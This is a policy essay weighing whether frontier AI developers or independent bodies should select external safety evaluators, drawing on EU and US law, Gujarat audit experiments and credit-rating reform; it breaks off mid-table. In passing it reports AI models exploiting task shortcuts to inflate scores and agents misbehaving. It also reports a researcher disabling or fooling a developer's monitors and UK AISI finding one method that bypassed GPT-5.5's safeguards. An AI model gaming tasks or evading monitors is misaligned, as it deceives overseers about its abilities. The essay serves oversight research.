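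Developers therefore want to know whom they are giving access to. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models that are ready or intended for public use. It provides helpful-only models or confidential information only when a test requires them, and under strict security. The Frontier Model Forum thinks evaluators should show they can handle privileged access before they receive it.

These are good reasons for vetting an evaluator, but most of them apply equally to an evaluator someone else has chosen. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, logs of which files an evaluator opens, staff screening and on-site rooms for reading documents, all of which other industries use. Hurel and colleagues assign each of their proposed controls to the developer, the evaluator or both. A body that assigned evaluators could require the same precautions.

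A developer might still have a sound objection to a particular evaluator, such as one with weak security or with staff who recently worked for a rival. The developer would also bear much of the loss from a leak, while the body that assigned the evaluator might lose little. These concerns support a right to object for stated reasons, which is much narrower than a right to choose. Choosing the evaluator also does not remove the danger that secrets will pass between competitors. METR held confidential information from four competing developers at once, with the agreement of all four.

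### The skill to draw out a model's full ability

The most technical argument concerns elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. OpenAI points out in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that a test score now depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and memory and lets it retry failed steps. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises when the harness preserved the relevant parts of a long run as it went on. Scores also depend on how many tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, the test allows. When UK AISI raised the limit on a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the new limit.

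An evaluator with a poor harness or a small budget may therefore report that a model can't do something dangerous when it can. OpenAI calls this kind of avoidable failure "a measurement failure". Poor testing can also exaggerate a model's ability. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours when METR discounted the runs in which human reviewers found that the model had exploited a shortcut.

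Supporters of developer choice can reasonably argue that a model's developers are well placed to judge who can test it. An outside body might assign an evaluator whose tests miss a serious danger, and the public would be falsely reassured. The Frontier Model Forum says that evaluators' methods vary in quality, that few organisations can do rigorous and secure work, and that developers must select evaluators carefully.

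However, much of the necessary knowledge can be passed on. OpenAI already gives evaluators guidance on getting the most out of its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding agent. It could give the same help to an evaluator it had not chosen. OpenAI's examples also include skilled work by outsiders. UK AISI used Codex to build a custom harness for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards, and its experts found a single method that got past them on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied.

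The playbook also makes it easier for others to judge an evaluator's competence. OpenAI wants reports to state what claim a test supports, which version of the system the evaluators tested, how much they spent on each attempt, how they drew out the model's abilities and how they checked for misleading results. A public body could use the same list to decide who is qualified. Miles Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), favour expert private auditors with deep and secure access, partly so that society need not depend entirely on governments' technical ability or on companies "grading their own homework". But OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, meaning whether a model would try to do harm. There is less agreement on what a good misalignment test looks like, so both a public body and the developer would find it harder to recognise a good tester.

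The expertise that lets a developer recognise the most skilled evaluators also lets it recognise the least skilled. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so a developer that wanted a reassuring result could get one by inviting an honest but mediocre evaluator. This possibility is not evidence that any company has done so. But developers' ability to identify skilled evaluators is a reason to let them choose only if they can also be relied on to want the most demanding test.

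### Whether outsiders are slow and elicit poorly

Developers can also complain that outside testing takes too long and misses some of what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum notes that tests which outsiders design and lead often need substantial time and resources, especially when they require new techniques. If the results understate the model's abilities, the company has delayed its work for little benefit.

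Evaluators can reply that developers create much of this weakness themselves. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was too little time to design new tests and far short of the European code's 20 business days. Limited access also makes evaluators' work less efficient. An evaluator who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers can estimate its performance more precisely than one who must sample answers repeatedly, and an evaluator who can retrain the model can more reliably estimate the worst it could do. More time and access should also produce fewer false alarms, which benefits the developer.

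The Frontier Risk Report gives this reply some support, since METR reached a firmer conclusion when it had deeper access. But METR was judging its own work and had gained experience since its earlier projects. A developer could test this by letting an evaluator report on a model after one week and again after four. If the later report found much more, the short window would be the problem; otherwise, the complaint about outsiders' skill would be stronger.

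### Fitting tests to the release schedule

A frontier developer may have only days between finishing a model and selling it. An evaluator the developer already knows can start quickly because it has already signed the agreements, its staff have passed the checks, and its software works with the developer's systems. A new evaluator might spend half of a one-week visit on these preparations.

This is a practical reason for preparing evaluators in advance. An outside body could keep a list of organisations that had already passed security checks and accepted standard contracts, then assign one when a developer told it of a coming release. Charnock and colleagues expect common standards to shorten negotiations over terms, and suggest that each company appoint a staff member to coordinate the evaluation. Neither measure depends on the developer choosing the evaluator. The scheme would need enough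 competent organisations for one to be free at short notice, and the Frontier Model Forum has remarked on how few there are, which is a serious difficulty.

The schedule also matters less for assessments that examine a company rather than a single model. METR intended its process to run periodically, independent of public releases. Companies use AI internally between launches, so an evaluator can study that use without delaying a launch. For tests before release, the length of the window may matter more than who chose the evaluator. An independently assigned evaluator with three working days would face much the same limits as the evaluators developers choose now.

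### Learning a developer's systems over time

Evaluators who return to the same company need less explanation and can ask better questions. OpenAI says sustained relationships help everyone involved keep ahead of new risks. METR's work with Anthropic is an example. An Anthropic employee initiated the March exercise on the company's monitors. METR's researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort, but METR judged that the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, and that current models would therefore find it very hard to do the same. METR used this result in the Frontier Risk Report two months later. METR's *Featured Research* also lists a May review of part of Anthropic's own risk report and the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, published in August.

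An evaluator gains this knowledge by working with a developer for a long time, whoever arranged the first visit. If a body assigned the evaluator to a company for several years, the evaluator would learn just as much. Developers can currently end the relationship after any engagement, which could interrupt that learning.

Long relationships also have a drawback that developers mention less often. Bucknall and colleagues explain that evaluators have confidential information too, above all their test questions. When an evaluator tests a model through the developer's API, the questions pass through the developer's servers. If they end up in the training data, later models may score well because they were trained on the answers. This was a reason for testing OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions from the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark rather than the fully secret set. OpenAI offers to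 retain none of an evaluator's data where the work requires it. An evaluator who tests models at every launch needs that assurance each time, or new questions.

### The warning that access would shrink

The last argument is that developers now let outsiders in by choice, and might offer only the access the law required if they lost control over who came. Hurel and colleagues report that security fears already lead developers to restrict access, and cite research that found some major companies allowing almost no outside access to their unreleased models. A law would probably have to list what a company must show its evaluators, and a reluctant company could show them nothing more. METR learned about some of the agents' misbehaviour because the companies volunteered it, and it offered them the option to withdraw quietly to encourage them to take part.

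Unlike the arguments from security, skill, speed and familiarity, this one is directly about who chooses. Vetting an assigned evaluator would not address the concern that a company will share less with someone it did not want. That prediction is plausible, especially for candid conversations and early warnings, which are hard to require by law.

But developers themselves would decide whether to reduce access, so the warning is better evidence of their bargaining power than of any safety benefit from letting them choose evaluators. The warning is strongest if assignment would replace voluntary work altogether. Governments could instead require one assigned evaluator and leave companies free to invite others, as OpenAI did with four organisations in November. A developer that valued outside advice would then have little reason to stop seeking it.

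Voluntary access can also be narrow, as the November agreements showed, so the question is whether companies would grant more or less access under a rule than they do now. Developers chose the evaluators in all the embedded arrangements of 2026, so nobody has yet seen how they would respond to losing that choice.

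## The case for limiting the choice to evaluators who meet outside standards

A developer could choose its own external evaluators from those whom an outside body had found independent and competent. It would still be free to favour one whose security it trusted or who already knew its systems. American public companies already hire their financial auditors this way, from firms that register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and submit to its inspections. The AI equivalent is a licensed evaluator, which US bills call an independent verification organization.

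### The proposed conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a general standard for outside evaluations, in 2025. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard's rule on financial conflicts, under which anyone who holds shares directly in a developer, or whose immediate family does, should take no part in evaluating that developer. The rule applies to individuals, so the evaluation organisation can still test the developer's models using other staff.

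The open letter that researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed and published on the day Anthropic chose Accenture covers the organisations that do the evaluating. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the conditions the signatories consider a minimum for embedded evaluators. Frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, which should have no "other significant commercial business" with them and should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings. The evaluator could still charge the company it examines a fee that stays the same whatever it reports.

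The January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for a cooling-off period for people who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. Without one, an engineer could leave a developer and immediately assess the work of former colleagues, or an auditor could go easy on a company that might soon offer them a job. The paper also calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and urges the field to find ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

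Kalkar and colleagues would also restrict the other services an evaluator sells. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from providing certain other services to the companies they audit, because the fees could exceed those for the audit or compromise the auditor's judgement. They argue that, for the same reason, an AI evaluator should not sell a developer advice or help with fixing the problems it finds.

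### How Accenture, METR and Transluce measure up

Developers have already chosen Accenture, METR and Transluce as embedded evaluators. All three appear to meet the standards for ownership and control. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, and Accenture is a large listed company that no AI developer controls. OpenAI claimed the right to approve the researchers Transluce sends, but that gives it influence over one project, not over how Transluce is run.

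Accenture clearly fails the condition on other business. The letter doesn't define "significant", but any reasonable definition would include Accenture's consulting practice built around Claude. METR says it takes no payment from developers, and Transluce takes none for its pilot. An evaluator needs the free model access and computing they receive to do the work, so it would be odd to count these as commercial business.

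A rule copied closely from Sarbanes-Oxley might miss Accenture's main conflict. The law restricts what an auditor sells to the company it audits, but Accenture's conflict comes mostly from selling Claude-based services to other businesses. The letter's wording is broad enough to cover both kinds of sale. The narrower rule might still apply to Goodfire, which is helping OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour in its models during training, if OpenAI pays for that help.

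METR and Transluce also meet the condition on payment, because they take none. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Nothing suggests that any of the money depends on the findings, but the terms aren't public, so outsiders can't check. The letter's phrase "or other reward" is harder to apply, because an evaluator may value access to the next model more than a fee. If a developer withdrew that access after a critical report, it would in effect have made a reward depend on the findings, even if the contract had no such term.

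The conditions on individuals are much harder to check. None of the accounts cited here lists the shareholdings or recent employers of the people on the three teams. This matters most for METR, because critics have pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. AEF-1's rule would require a METR employee whose spouse held Anthropic shares to stay off the Anthropic team. It wouldn't cover a friendship or a donor who had invested in Anthropic, so METR could comply in full without satisfying its critics. OpenAI's embedded agreements include cooling-off periods, but these protect its secrets by making evaluators wait before joining a rival. A wait before joining OpenAI itself would protect the findings.

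On this evidence, the letter's conditions would have stopped Anthropic from choosing Accenture as an embedded evaluator but allowed it to choose METR and Transluce. Anthropic could still have hired Accenture as an adviser for its knowledge of how businesses use AI. Accenture's tests would then have helped Anthropic's own staff, and someone else would have checked Anthropic's claims.

An evaluator could meet all the letter's conditions and still not be free to publish. Anthropic told Reuters, for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, that the evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and decide what to publish. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from firms new to the work while those firms learn how its models operate. Amodei had written a month earlier that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".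 To judge independence, a licensing body would therefore need to check the contract as well as who owns and pays the evaluator.

### Testing competence

Rules about financial conflicts are easier to write than rules about skill. Fathom, which supports licensing, gives part of the reason in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*. A model can give different answers to the same question, so passing a test once proves little, and a system that passed last month may behave differently today. A licensing body therefore can't just check that an evaluator followed a list of steps.

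Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing from forensic science, where laboratories take proficiency tests. Some of these tests could be mixed into routine work, so that evaluators don't know which cases are tests. An AI version might plant a known flaw in a model and record which evaluators found it. Kalkar and colleagues would license evaluators only for specific kinds of work, so a license to assess AI tutors in schools would not cover assessing a model's hacking ability. Where no validated method exists for a question, the evaluator should disclose this. That would apply to much of the work on misalignment, where OpenAI itself leaves open how outsiders should test.

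According to Kalkar and colleagues, the criteria and institutions needed to certify AI evaluators do not exist yet. For now, anyone judging an evaluator's competence has to rely on its published work. This favours METR over Accenture's Faculty in tests for dangerous behaviour, and established evaluators over new ones.

### Who would set and enforce the standard

Evaluators wrote much of the current guidance. Conrad Stosz of Transluce is the first-named author of AEF-1, and Charles Foster and Michael Chen of METR are co-authors. Staff of METR, Transluce and Apollo Research also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. Transluce's launch event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the Forum as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations. The evaluators' experience makes the conditions practical, but they may also write conditions that suit them better than newcomers.

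*Frontier AI Auditing* partly answers this by proposing an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. Kalkar and colleagues would bar such a body from doing evaluations itself, so that it doesn't compete with the evaluators it licenses. They don't think it has to be a government agency. ABET, a private nonprofit, has long accredited American engineering degrees using published criteria and review by other experts, and a body like it would be less exposed to political changes and government pay limits.

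Professional associations could do some of this without new laws. In *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, recommends that associations publish membership criteria, vet applicants, investigate complaints and expel members where appropriate. This would help a developer that wanted to show it had chosen well, but it wouldn't stop another developer from hiring an expelled member.

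### The rules in law

Lawmakers have begun to write parts of this approach into law. The table gives each measure's status in October 2026, and the US entries follow the review by Kalkar and colleagues. The review describes no rule for assigning evaluators to companies under any of these measures. Entries are marked "inferred" where the absence of such a rule in the review is the only basis for saying that the developer may choose.

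| Measure | Status | Who approves evaluators | Who picks one | Whether an evaluation is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, Appendix 3.5 | Published July 2025; companies decide whether to sign | No outside body in advance | Developer | Yes for signatories, with exceptions |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026; designations due by 2028 | Government Operations Agency | Developer, if it wants one | No |
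| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026; auditors must register by 2029 | Government Operations Agency keeps the register | Company that wants an audit (inferred) | No; only registration is |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | No body named; auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" | Developer | Yes, every year, for large frontier developers |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026; pilot programme | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | Company that volunteers (inferred) | No |
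| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Developer (inferred) | Yes, every six months, for very large frontier developers |

The European clause, the oldest of these, requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote it. Under the code, a qualified evaluator has expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models and adequate information security. But the developer itself applies these criteria when choosing an evaluator. It can also do without an outside evaluator if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early, for example through a public call, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether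 the risk is acceptable.

Some people read the code and the EU's AI Act together as implying a need for independent auditors, according to a January article on the launch of a nonprofit that promotes AI audits (Fortune, 2026). The exceptions weaken that reading because they sometimes allow a company to comply without an independent auditor.

Under SB 813, California designates evaluators that demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but developers can still hire evaluators without the designation. AB 1405 adds a public register of AI auditors, which should help customers check who an auditor is, though being listed isn't evidence that the auditor is good.

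Illinois requires large frontier developers to retain a third-party auditor every year, but no state agency licenses the auditors or decides in advance whether one is financially independent. The phrase "financially independent" can't plausibly rule out every fee, because companies normally pay the auditors they retain. It could rule out an auditor with Accenture's other business interests, but a regulator or court would have to decide that. The audit may also be narrower than it sounds. Kalkar and colleagues describe it as covering assessments of catastrophic risk, but the passage that Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". An auditor could satisfy that wording by checking that the developer had written and followed its safety framework, without testing the model.

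Connecticut's pilot gives companies an incentive to volunteer for assessment. If an approved evaluator passes their AI systems, they can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This also gives them a reason to prefer whichever evaluator is most likely to pass them. The pilot covers AI systems in general, not only frontier models, so it may provide little evidence of how licensing would work for a developer like OpenAI.

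The FRONTIER AI Act, still a bill, is the only measure in the table that would combine outside licensing with compulsory evaluation. Licensed evaluators would check that the largest developers were controlling catastrophic risks, and CAISI would develop evaluation frameworks and standards. A separate federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license evaluators for audits twice a year, but would also override some state laws on AI and protect evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That protection might draw more firms into the work, but it would remove one penalty for carelessness. An Ohio bill introduced in December 2025 would let the state's attorney general withdraw a licence if an evaluator lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

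### Choosing the most lenient approved evaluator

A developer with five approved evaluators to choose from could still choose the one least likely to embarrass it. Approval did not prevent this in credit rating. Kalkar and colleagues recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-designated rating agencies, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. This example shows that a licence alone isn't enough, though it doesn't establish that AI developers do the same as the banks.

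Supporters of licensing can add rules that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms of engagement for this purpose. Kalkar and colleagues would have the evaluator register a plan before testing starts, stating the question, the methods and the evidence it needs. They would also let it report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company could not win a pass by withholding information. The licensing body would inspect some engagements at random, along with high-consequence ones and any that drew credible complaints, and would make evaluators redo unsupported work at their own expense. An evaluator could lose its licence for serious or repeated failures. A developer could also publish the name of every approved evaluator it approached and its reasons for any change of evaluator. This would take little effort and make shopping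 easier to detect.

These rules would work best against an evaluator whose work was visibly poor. They would do less to distinguish between two competent evaluators, one of whom habitually gave the developer the benefit of the doubt. A licensing body could tell them apart only if it had a reliable way of knowing what they should have found, and it has none for misalignment. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that licensing is insufficient and would also have a separate fund assign the evaluator. But even weak licensing would raise the standard of the least demanding evaluator a developer could hire, and the letter's condition on other business would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest among the embedded evaluators chosen in 2026.

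### Whether enough evaluators would qualify

Few organisations can do this work now, and demand could grow quickly. Kalkar and colleagues say leading developers release a model about every two months, and they think an evaluation of one version needs reassessing when the company deploys an update. Assessing the largest developers every six months would keep a handful of evaluators busy without covering every new model.

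Funding is another limit. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that evaluators are mostly nonprofits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that they need "a viable business model". A ban on other business with developers would remove one source of income. The evaluators that remained would depend more on assessment fees or on donors, whose interests may then come into question.

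Supporters expect that a legal requirement would attract new evaluators. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER AI Act would create a market for independent verification and draw in engineers, cyber security researchers, auditors and eventually insurers. This is plausible, though a fast-growing market might attract firms that are better at paperwork than at testing. Kalkar and colleagues and *Frontier AI Auditing* would both let organisations combine skills in consortia or through subcontractors, so that no single organisation would need expertise in both biology and hacking. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes tiers of certification. The 2028 start dates in California and Illinois give evaluators some time to prepare.

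Strict standards could do harm alongside an exception like the EU's, which lets a developer release a model without outside testing if it finds no qualified evaluator. The harder it is to qualify, the more often a developer can truthfully claim the exception. A law could avoid this by accepting a less qualified evaluator when no better one was available, and requiring the report to make its limits clear. That would weaken the standard, but an imperfect test would usually be more useful than none.

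### Excluding the people with the skill

Conflict-of-interest rules most affect the people who know most about frontier models. The Fortune commentary concedes that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies. Kalkar and colleagues add that the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators they already contract. They cite research by Bogen and colleagues, which found that the two groups share social networks and have similar ideas about AI risk, and warned of a "monoculture". This overlap can be a reason to relax the conflict rules, to avoid losing skilled evaluators, or to tighten them, to limit the closeness between the groups.

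The individual rules are less restrictive than they first appear. Under AEF-1's rule, a former OpenAI employee with OpenAI shares could not assess OpenAI, but could assess Anthropic or sell the shares. The employee's organisation could assign other staff to OpenAI in the meantime. The letter's condition on other business is stricter because it excludes the whole organisation, but the skilled nonprofits that developers already use seem able to meet it.

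Cooling-off periods would have greater drawbacks. They would keep the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October from assessing the company when their knowledge was most useful. New models appear so often that much of that knowledge would be out of date after a year. Even without a cooling-off rule, OpenAI could reasonably object to these researchers as assessors because of their dispute with it. An evaluator might instead interview them as witnesses, and so use what they know without having them write the findings.

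Developers have themselves considered restrictions that would reduce the supply of evaluators. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the measures under discussion included a ban on evaluators embedded at one company working at another at the same time. METR has since agreed to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban on whole organisations evidently did not take effect. Under such a ban, any developer that hired METR would have made it unavailable to all the others, shrinking the pool more than any of the independence rules.

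## The case for assigning evaluators independently of the developer

An approved list limits which evaluators a developer can hire, but the developer still chooses from the list. Supporters of independent assignment, under which someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator, think this remaining choice is enough to bias the results.

The argument for independent assignment requires only that a developer prefer evaluators who give it the benefit of the doubt, not that anyone lie. If the developer keeps inviting those evaluators back, they gain experience and influence while stricter ones get less work. Evaluators who want to return also have a reason to phrase doubtful findings gently. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in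 consulting fees, and looked away when signs of fraud appeared.

A developer can influence an evaluator by choosing it or by paying it, so taking away only one of these powers may not make the evaluator independent. METR accepts no money from developers, but it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. An evaluator chosen by a public body could still come under pressure if the developer negotiated the fee and could delay paying it. Some regulators separate these powers. Kalkar and colleagues describe how the UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm pays.

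### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The main empirical support for independent assignment comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there that could cause heavy pollution must submit an environmental audit every year, and from 1996 each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The state already had several of the safeguards that supporters of licensing want for AI. The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, certified audit teams and reviewed their certificates every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

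*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers before the experiment began that the audits were unreliable. Plants that reported a price had paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, and some audits reportedly cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). Taking and analysing the required samples at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking them all.

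The researchers and the board tried a different system for two years. In 2009 they randomly divided 633 candidate plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups, then removed those that turned out not to need an audit. That left 233 plants under the new system and 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, giving each audit firm plants in proportion to its number of certified teams. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the average cost of the work and left a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges visited unannounced, typically about ten days later, to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year the researchers also linked pay to accuracy, paying 52,500 rupees per audit to the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks, 40,000 to the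 next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, so that researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the re-checks were over it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across eight air and water pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but its auditors still reported more readings just under the particle limit than the re-checks found.

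In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported compliance less often at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. A stricter comparison of each firm's reports with the re-checks found a difference in the same direction, but the result is less certain (p = 0.12).

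The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, or about 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network. Almost all the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also inflate the estimate, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it by roughly a third to a half.

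### Which of the four changes worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately, so the 80% reduction can't be attributed to random assignment alone. They think the parts depended on each other. A central pool would have done little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment would have done little if the fee had been too low to cover the measurements. With re-checks alone, auditors who wanted to be hired again would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency.

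There is some evidence about individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at its plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, while true pollution there was apparently falling. That suggests the bonus made auditors report more honestly, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. Auditors' reports on plants in the old system also became more accurate soon after a re-check, which suggests that checking helps even where the plant picks the auditor. No comparable evidence isolates the effect of assigning auditors by draw.

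Gujarat adopted much of the package. Under rules dated January 2015, software assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can decide who examines which plant. Plants still pay for the audits, at a fixed cost, but no longer choose the auditor. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says the rules also require someone to double-check the auditors' work. J-PAL gives no figures for the accuracy of audits since then, and Duflo and colleagues had warned that the benefits might fade, for example if the re-checkers began colluding with the auditors.

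The Gujarat result applies only partly to AI. An AI evaluator can repeat a hacking test on a saved copy of the model, just as an engineer can sample the same chimney a few days later. But misalignment has no agreed test, so a second team that disagreed with the first might not be more accurate. Gujarat's regulator could also penalize a plant over what an honest report revealed, whereas an alarming AI evaluation often has no fixed legal consequence. And Gujarat's auditors sold a cheap, standard service, while several leading AI evaluators are nonprofits that take no fee, so any pressure on them to be lenient would come more through access to models than through money.

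The researchers do not recommend copying the experiment exactly. They suggest assigning an examiner for more than a year when it needs a long time to learn a client's systems. That advice suits frontier developers, whose training and monitoring systems can take an outsider months to understand.

### The American attempt to assign credit rating agencies

In 2010 the US Senate voted to stop banks from choosing which agency gave the first rating to their structured finance products, which are securities backed by pools of mortgages or other loans. Because banks chose and paid the agencies, they had been able to shop for top ratings before the 2008 crisis. Senator Al Franken of Minnesota proposed that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, create a board within 180 days to choose the agency instead.

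The amendment barred issuers from asking for a particular agency and required the board to consider a lottery or a rotation, according to Vote Smart's *Credit Rating Agency Board*. MinnPost (2010) reported that the board could also use a partly random formula that gave more weight to agencies that had performed well. The Senate adopted the amendment by 64 to 35, with 11 Republicans in favour, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 146*. Rating agencies complained that assignment would remove their incentive to improve. CEPR (2010), a Washington think tank, replied that the SEC could easily track how accurate each agency's ratings were. A formula based on that record would reward better ratings, though it can take years for defaults to reveal a bad rating.

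Senator Christopher Dodd, who was managing the wider bill, opposed the amendment. He thought the idea had merit but needed more study because it might have unintended consequences across the financial industry, according to a news report quoted in Daily Kos' *This is a big victory for financial reform*. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, followed his approach. According to SEC documents, section 939F told the SEC to study the matter first, then set up an assignment system as it "determines is necessary or appropriate", giving thorough consideration to the Senate's version.

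The SEC sought views in its *Solicitation of Comment To Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) on whether a public or private utility, or a self-regulatory body, could assign rating agencies. According to PolicyRisk's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings*, the law also required the SEC to study how such a body would set fees, whether assignment would raise legal problems, and whether it would create a moral hazard for the government. For example, investors might treat an assigned agency's rating as officially backed and do less checking of their own.

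In December 2012, SEC staff delivered the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*. It compared an assignment system with two alternatives: changing an existing rule on conflicts of interest, or finding other ways to pay the rating agencies. According to the law firm Orrick, the report recommended holding a roundtable. Its title page states that the Commission had expressed no view on the findings. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 but has never adopted an assignment system, although section 939F was still in the US Code in April 2026.

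The most direct reason the SEC never built the system is that Congress removed the deadline and let the agency decide whether to act. The SEC could delay indefinitely without formally rejecting the system, and the questions about fees, legal authority and government responsibility gave it reasons to wait. Because the system was never built, the episode provides no evidence about whether assigned ratings would have been more accurate. It does suggest that if an AI law orders a study and lets a regulator decide afterwards, developers may keep choosing their own evaluators for many years.

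### Proposals for AI

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the leading companies of 2025, they estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million each, similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would move evaluators to a different developer after a set period. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

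The proposal relies on the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money. That would make the fund quicker to start, but a company could presumably stop contributing after a report it disliked. Kalkar and colleagues see a similar weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, and the trust, not Meta, employs the board's members, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

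Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make payment compulsory by law. They point to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which collects fees from listed companies, and to the fees drug companies pay towards the US government's review of new medicines. AI developers would pay in advance, with fees based on how many model families they have, how much those models change and how hard they are to assess. The fund administrator would keep the money in separate accounts, including one for re-testing and incidents and one for training and new evaluators. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block the account for re-testing and incidents. A public body would approve the administrator's budget and fees.

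In this scheme, evaluators would bid for each assignment by submitting a test plan. A committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules would first judge the bids on skill, security and staffing, then compare the costs of those that qualified. If several were good enough, it would rotate the work among them or choose by open competition. The developer could challenge the choice only by documenting a conflict of interest or a gap in the evaluator's qualifications. The evaluator would receive its fee as it completed agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. This rule would still allow a bonus like Gujarat's, which rewarded auditors when their reports agreed with a re-check, regardless of how much pollution they reported.

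Anthropic accepted part of the principle when it said that funding should eventually be pooled or public. It did not say whether it would still choose its evaluator under pooled funding.

The European Union's AI Act already provides for regulators to appoint evaluators. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer is following the law, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint experts to carry out the evaluation, who must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI providers. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act scheduled these enforcement powers to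 start in August 2026.

Article 92 is for investigations, not routine testing. A developer following the EU's code of practice still picks the evaluators who test its model before release. But the Commission can appoint a different evaluator if it doubts the result, which gives the developer a reason to choose one whose findings a second evaluation would confirm.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who picks the examiner | Method | Status |
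|---|---|---|---|---|
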